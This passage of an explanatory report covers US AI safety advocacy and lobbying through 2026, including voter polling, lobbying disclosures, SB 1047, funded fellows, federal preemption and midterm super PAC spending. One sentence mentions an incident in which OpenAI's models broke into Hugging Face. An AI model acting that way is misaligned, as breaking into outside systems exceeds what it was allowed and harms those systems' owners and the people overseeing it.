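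The Center planned to bring hundreds of these volunteers to Washington in autumn 2025, but it ran out of money that spring. It had started its grassroots work late, with the first event held after the 118th Congress ended, and had little time to find out whether that work was more effective than sending its own lobbyists.

### Opinion polls as an argument

Most people never write to Congress, so advocates also used polls to show what voters thought. Green-Lowe observed that Congress wants laws to be popular as well as good. Many of the poll results came from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that appeared in 2023 and is separate from the Center for AI Policy. AIPI gave some of its results to journalists first, so lawmakers could read about them in the news.

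AIPI's first widely reported poll, conducted by YouGov, found that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it and 14% opposed one. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* adds that 76% saw AI as a potential threat to human existence, including 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. Anthropic's Jack Clark remarked that elite and popular opinion seemed to diverge. The agreement between the parties was probably the most useful finding for advocates, because it could show nervous staffers that concern about AI was not limited to the other party.

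TIME reported that in late June 2024 AIPI polled 1,040 Americans about competition with China, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. Respondents could choose between a "careful controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries and a faster effort to build the most powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* (2024).

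The question's wording helped produce that answer. One option mentioned stopping terrorists, and few people would choose against that. A question that linked faster development to curing disease, and caution to losing to China, might have produced a very different result. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that answers about AI depend heavily on the question's framing, who answers it, and when.

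Sceptical lawmakers can also reply that agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. Someone who wants an AI agency may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. Members also can't tell from voters' worry which bill to support. A Fox News poll's headline was that voters wanted to go slow on AI but did not know who should steer. Legislators may also not be interested in public opinion. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a field experiment which found that most state legislators did not care about learning what the public thought. They might care more about numbers from their own districts, but national polls rarely provide these.

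The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has since improved its method. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Most of the policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, and AIPI asked several of them in more than one form. Voters still preferred required safeguards to no regulation. This is a good reply to the complaint about leading questions, though AIPI chose the objections and recruited respondents from opt-in online panels.

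The same poll covered preemption, which Congress was then debating. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passed federal rules, and another 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, and even among Republicans no more than 20% would. These figures were more useful to advocates than evidence of general worry about AI because they concerned a choice members had to make.

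YouGov polls found similar unease. That spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose several answers; 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". In another poll, for The Economist, 71% said AI was developing too quickly, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

The objection that voters have more pressing concerns is harder to answer, but AI has become one of those concerns for some people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Among people with jobs, 41% were at least somewhat worried that they would lose work or hours because of AI. Such voters can tell a congressional office exactly how AI affects the district, which staff say they want to hear. However, a representative could satisfy many of them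 by blocking a data centre, without voting for safety tests.

In AIPI's 2026 poll, voters preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation. This supports the case for audits and testing better than the case for PauseAI's indefinite pause. AIPI conducted the poll a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so it doesn't measure whether that incident made voters want stricter rules.

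## Company lobbying and privately funded advisers

Polls suggested that most voters wanted safeguards on AI. But according to lobbyists and academics in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, published before the 2024 election, the people who explained AI to Congress that year mostly worked for companies. When safety advocates asked congressional staffers for new duties on developers, the staffers had often already heard from the developers.

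### How many organizations lobbied on AI

Most counts of AI lobbying come from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in US politics. It searches quarterly lobbying reports for the terms "AI" and "artificial intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, gives a wider count that also includes self-driving cars, facial recognition and other related subjects.

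| Organizations | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 458 or 460 | All of 2023 | OpenSecrets |
| 566 | All of 2023 | Public Citizen, with more subjects |
| 462 | Part of 2024 | OpenSecrets |
| More than 550 | First half of 2024 | OpenSecrets |
| 648 | All of 2024 | OpenSecrets |

The two OpenSecrets figures for 2023 probably differ because some organizations file late or correct their reports. The figures for 2024 differ mostly because they were compiled at different times. An organization that lobbies on AI in any quarter counts for the whole year, so the total grows as reports come in, and the figure of 462 is almost certainly based on fewer reports than the figure of 550. ABC News misleadingly compared the 462 with the total for all of 2023 and described slight growth.

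Over the full year, the number rose 41%, from 458 to 648. Some reports gave the increase as 141%, apparently because 648 is 141% of 458. The steepest growth came a year earlier, when the number nearly tripled.

The 566 organizations that Public Citizen counted hired 3,410 lobbyists in 2023, with each person counted once per client. These were 2,136 different people, or about four for each member of Congress. Corporations and business groups hired 85% of the 3,410. Only a fifth worked for technology companies, and the rest represented banks, carmakers, insurers, universities and others. A bank's lobbyist who asks about fraud detection may have no opinion on frontier models. The counts therefore show how much competition advocates faced for staffers' time, but not how many lobbyists opposed safety rules.

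### What a disclosure form shows and hides

A lobbying report lists the client, the lobbyists, the subjects and often the bills they discussed, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the total amount spent. It does not list the members or staffers they met. *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the education company Andrew Ng founded, notes that the forms don't show which side a client took, how much of the money went to AI lobbying, or what the client spent on advertising and campaign contributions. The American Medical Association, for example, reported spending $21.2 million on lobbying in a year when AI was one of its many subjects. OpenAI and an opponent of the AI Safety Institute could have filed almost identical reports about S. 4178, the Senate bill to establish the institute.

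For the same reason, the $957 million that organizations that lobbied on AI spent in 2023 is not a measure of spending on AI. The totals for companies that mainly develop AI are more informative.

| Company | Lobbying in 2023 | Lobbying in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 |
| Cohere | $70,000 | $230,000 |
| Meta, on all subjects | $19.3 million | $24.4 million |

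The Center for AI Policy gave different totals for OpenAI's lobbying spending, $380,000 in 2023 and $1.13 million in 2024. The 2023 figure may count some fees twice, since a company's own report normally includes what it pays outside firms. The 2024 figure is probably incomplete.

OpenAI had three contract lobbyists in 2023 and 15 by the middle of 2024, including the former Republican senator Norm Coleman. Its global affairs department had grown to 35 people. OpenAI's operation was still small compared with that of Microsoft, which spent nearly $20 million on lobbying over the two years.

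The safety groups had much less money. The Center for AI Policy needed about $1.6 million a year for all its work, less than OpenAI alone reported for lobbying in 2024. The gap widens if one includes the trade associations that represented OpenAI and other companies, though those associations also worked on subjects that did not concern the safety groups.

### Teaching sessions and the companies' arguments

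In 2024, the companies devoted much of their work to explaining how AI works, using slides and briefing papers. Craig Albright of the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, told the Associated Press that teaching was "the primary thing that we do" and that members of Congress wanted it. A session that doesn't discuss a particular law may not have to appear in a lobbying report.

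Varun Krovi explained that a lobbyist who offers to answer technical questions, without asking for a vote, gains the trust of members and their staff and can draw on it later. Krovi worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so the safety side used this method too. However, it had fewer people to teach lawmakers, and universities lacked the computing power to study the newest models themselves. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology hosted lawmakers in Boston and held briefings in Washington, but Max Tegmark, who teaches there, compared the effort to explaining something to a person in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

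Lobbyists who taught lawmakers about AI also promoted their own policy views. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who follows AI closely, said lobbyists constantly told him not to copy the European Union, which had just passed a broad AI law. He had not heard anyone defend it. Some lawmakers and lobbyists credited the industry's campaign with the absence of any federal AI regulation. Lobbyists have an obvious reason to believe this, and Congress passed so few laws that most AI bills would have failed anyway.

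Companies supported some legislation. OpenAI, for example, backed the bills on the AI Safety Institute and on computing resources for researchers, neither of which would have given it new duties. The companies' representatives opposed compulsory rules with much the same arguments that Martin Casado made at the eighth Senate forum. They said the rules would help China, burden start-ups that could not afford lawyers and auditors, and make it too risky to publish open models.

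The argument about start-ups is sound for rules that cover every developer, but a law can exempt those below a certain size, as most of the frontier AI proposals did. The argument about open models is harder to answer, because a developer loses control of a model once people have downloaded it. Safety advocates saw this as a reason for caution before release, while companies thought it meant the developer should not be held responsible.

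### The California delegation and SB 1047

Eight members of Congress made several of these arguments in August 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have regulated developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or extremely costly damage, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued a company whose failure to take reasonable care led to such harm. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

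On 15 August, Zoe Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter to veto the bill if it reached him. They acknowledged that members of Congress rarely comment on state legislation. They argued that the science of testing AI was too young, and that the bill relied on federal guidance NIST had not yet written. They also thought Wiener had focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. They warned that developers would stop publishing open models if they could be liable for what other people did with them, and that companies might leave California or withhold products there.

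Wiener and the groups that sponsored his bill, among them Encode Justice and Krovi's Action Fund, replied that the bill required little more of the largest developers than they had already promised. At a summit in Seoul in May, the leading companies had committed to testing for severe risks. No start-up could reach the threshold without spending $100 million on one model. The duty to shut a model down did not cover copies outside the developer's control. A company could not avoid the bill by leaving California, because it applied to anyone who did business there. Wiener said he would have preferred a federal law, but Congress had passed hardly any major technology regulation in decades.

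The reply about moving was decisive, and the one about start-ups was nearly decisive. The members were partly right about open models, since a developer might still have been held responsible for harm done with a modified copy. Their strongest point was about missing standards, because a company can't easily know what "reasonable care" requires when nobody has agreed on the tests. But that was also a reason for Congress to act. Lofgren did cosponsor the House bill on the AI Safety Institute in September, which would have had NIST develop such tests, but both that bill and the Senate's failed.

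Nobody has shown that companies asked for the letter. Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna represented parts of Silicon Valley, so technology companies and their employees were also their constituents and could reach them without a campaign. Nancy Pelosi of San Francisco opposed the bill separately. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. A year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

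### Fellows paid by outside donors

Outside funders also paid some of the advisers who worked in congressional offices. Scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since the 1970s, and offices welcome them because they are experts the offices don't have to pay. The need for them grew after Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

Two fellowship programmes were particularly important for AI. TechCongress has placed engineers and other technologists in congressional offices since 2016, mostly with money from foundations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service began in 2022 and places people who know about AI or biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its main donor was Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Fellows in Congress do much the same work as legislative assistants, such as preparing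 questions for hearings and helping draft bills.

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for a network of AI advisers in Washington, including Horizon fellows with the Senate Commerce and House Science committees. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has given a lot of money to reduce extreme risks from AI. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention away from existing harms. They also suspected that licensing would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, because people at Open Philanthropy had financial or personal connections to both companies. In December, Politico described AI fellows in Senate offices whose programme, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, received money from Google, Microsoft and other technology companies.

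The programmes answered that donors did not choose the fellows or decide where they went. Offices interviewed and picked candidates themselves, and a fellow then worked for the member. Horizon said it did not send people to promote a particular policy.

That answers the charge that donors gave fellows instructions, but it doesn't fully answer the subtler charge that donors gain influence by choosing whom to fund. A donor who pays for experts on catastrophic AI risk increases the number of staffers who consider it important, even if nobody tells them what to say. The same applies to a company that pays for fellows who are comfortable with its technology. Politico's evidence about who funded the fellows is stronger than its evidence that the funding affected any bill. The two groups of donors also wanted rather different things, at least on compulsory rules, so they can't both have got their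 way.

Ted Cruz's July 2024 amendment on outside fellows suggests that the complaint reached senators, although the amendment covered federal agencies, not Congress. Publicly funding more experts would address the problem directly, while banning outside fellows without replacing them would make offices depend more on the companies' teaching sessions.

### Preemption by moratorium, order and lawsuit

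Companies had learned from SB 1047 that one large state could write rules for the whole industry. In 2025, Republican leaders and much of the industry tried to prevent this with federal preemption. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of that year's budget bill. Supporters chose that bill because the Senate can pass certain budget measures with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Cruz rewrote the provision as a condition for federal broadband money so that it would qualify.

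On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the preemption provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because a compromise between Cruz and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn had just collapsed, and even the provision's supporters voted to drop it once it was clearly lost. Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill later that year and failed again.

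President Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that would treat some state requirements as already preempted. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center says neither the President nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

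No court had settled the question, but pressure could affect state legislation without a ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before a judge decided. In Utah, the White House wrote to a Republican leader that a bill by Doug Fiefia, another Republican, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

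### The Great American AI Act

Under Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, large developers would report to the government, plan for severe harms and admit auditors, and the federal testing centre would receive $300 million. In return, the draft would suspend some state AI laws for three years.

Critics thought the draft would make the states give up too much. In Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen objected that it relied on federal standards that did not yet exist. The Tech Oversight Project, which also opposed the draft, paid for and published surveys in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed weakening their states' laws on catastrophic risk. Advocates rarely had figures for a member's own district. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers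 from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze and warned that companies would use it in court.

The Frontier Act, which the two representatives introduced on 23 July, limited the preemption to developers' duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, set rules for businesses that use AI, and apply their general laws. If the act had applied to Fiefia's Utah bill, the state could not have made a frontier developer publish a safety plan or report an incident within 15 days, but could probably have required a plan to protect children who use chatbots.

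The industry's case was mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Its economist expected some $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as AI was adopted faster, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about growth. The group's count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 is better evidence of a burden, although a given company would be unaffected by many of them.

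### OpenAI's appeal to Congress

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. OpenAI wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and shared measures of how far AI was automating AI research. It also emailed congressional offices that day, urging them to "act now", according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

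Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly because it thought the federal government should regulate frontier AI. It now endorsed four more California bills, on independent assessments, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lehane acknowledged that the company had previously declined to support some of them. He called the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states would agree on common rules and Congress would later make them national.

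Lehane kept parts of the older arguments. He wanted the rules to cover only a handful of rich laboratories, not start-ups, and he did not want them to become a policy against open models. Opponents of SB 1047 had used these points to argue against the bill, but Lehane used them to describe whom a law should cover.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) argued that large laboratories already did everything OpenAI wanted to require, so the rules would mainly burden smaller competitors. That argument is less persuasive for a law limited to the largest developers. Requiring what companies already do is also useful, because a company can abandon a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, as OpenAI did with the team it had promised a fifth of its computing power. A better criticism is that Lehane did not ask in his article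 for the licensing agency that Sam Altman had proposed to senators in 2023. His proposal left OpenAI to decide when to stop its own development until governments agreed on a standard.

Later that month, Lehane supported the Frontier Act's compulsory audits at a meeting with lawmakers, but OpenAI did not endorse the rest of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Ten House members, including Obernolte, Trahan and Ted Lieu, asked their leaders to take up AI legislation at once. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that Speaker Johnson cancelled the last day of votes that week and the House left early for the campaign. In the Senate, talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

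### Money in the 2026 elections

Meanwhile, some of OpenAI's backers were funding a campaign in the opposite direction. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is a super PAC, a group that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI said the Brockmans' gift was personal.

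A rival network, Public First, supported stricter regulation. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation co-founded it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written his state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Using campaign finance records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts the total for his race slightly higher, with $15 million spent for Bores and $8 million against him. He lost in June, although his side had spent nearly twice as much.

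Leading the Future lost some support because of the victory. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman withdrew from a plan to give another $25 million. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
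| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, by the first count | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is not very impressive, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of its winners may also disappoint the group. The Utah Democrat Ben McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails, and Florida's new governor, Byron Donalds, endorsed state AI rules after the group had spent over $2 million on him. Public First's winners included Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will be able to propose federal legislation.

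Neither side won a clear victory with its money, but the balance had changed since 2024. Supporters of regulation could now outspend their opponents in an election, though largely with money from people who had become rich through AI. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thought members of Congress would fear those voters more than they feared super PACs.

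### Preemption in December 2026

The election gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, starting in January. Trahan is rewriting the Frontier Act for the new Congress and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues. She published a summary on 19 November that proposes "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. She also wants developers to disclose when AI systems help build new models, and to have that work audited.

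Under the original bargain in June, companies would have accepted federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones. With a federal floor, they would have the duties but perhaps little relief, since California or New York could still impose stricter rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that companies need one consistent national standard and that small businesses suffer most without it. Fiefia would let Congress deal with catastrophic risks that cross state borders and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the Washington panel on 1 December where both spoke. Butler, who was also there, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would leave fewer conflicts to argue about.

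Someone would also have to decide which state laws were stricter. A law that demanded faster incident reports but exempted more companies would be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text that might settle this.

Cruz, who is about to lose the Commerce Committee's chair, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Democrats will need support from Republicans such as Cruz because their 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump could veto whatever passes. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, also pointed to the 60-vote requirement and said that anyone serious about regulation would need a broad coalition.
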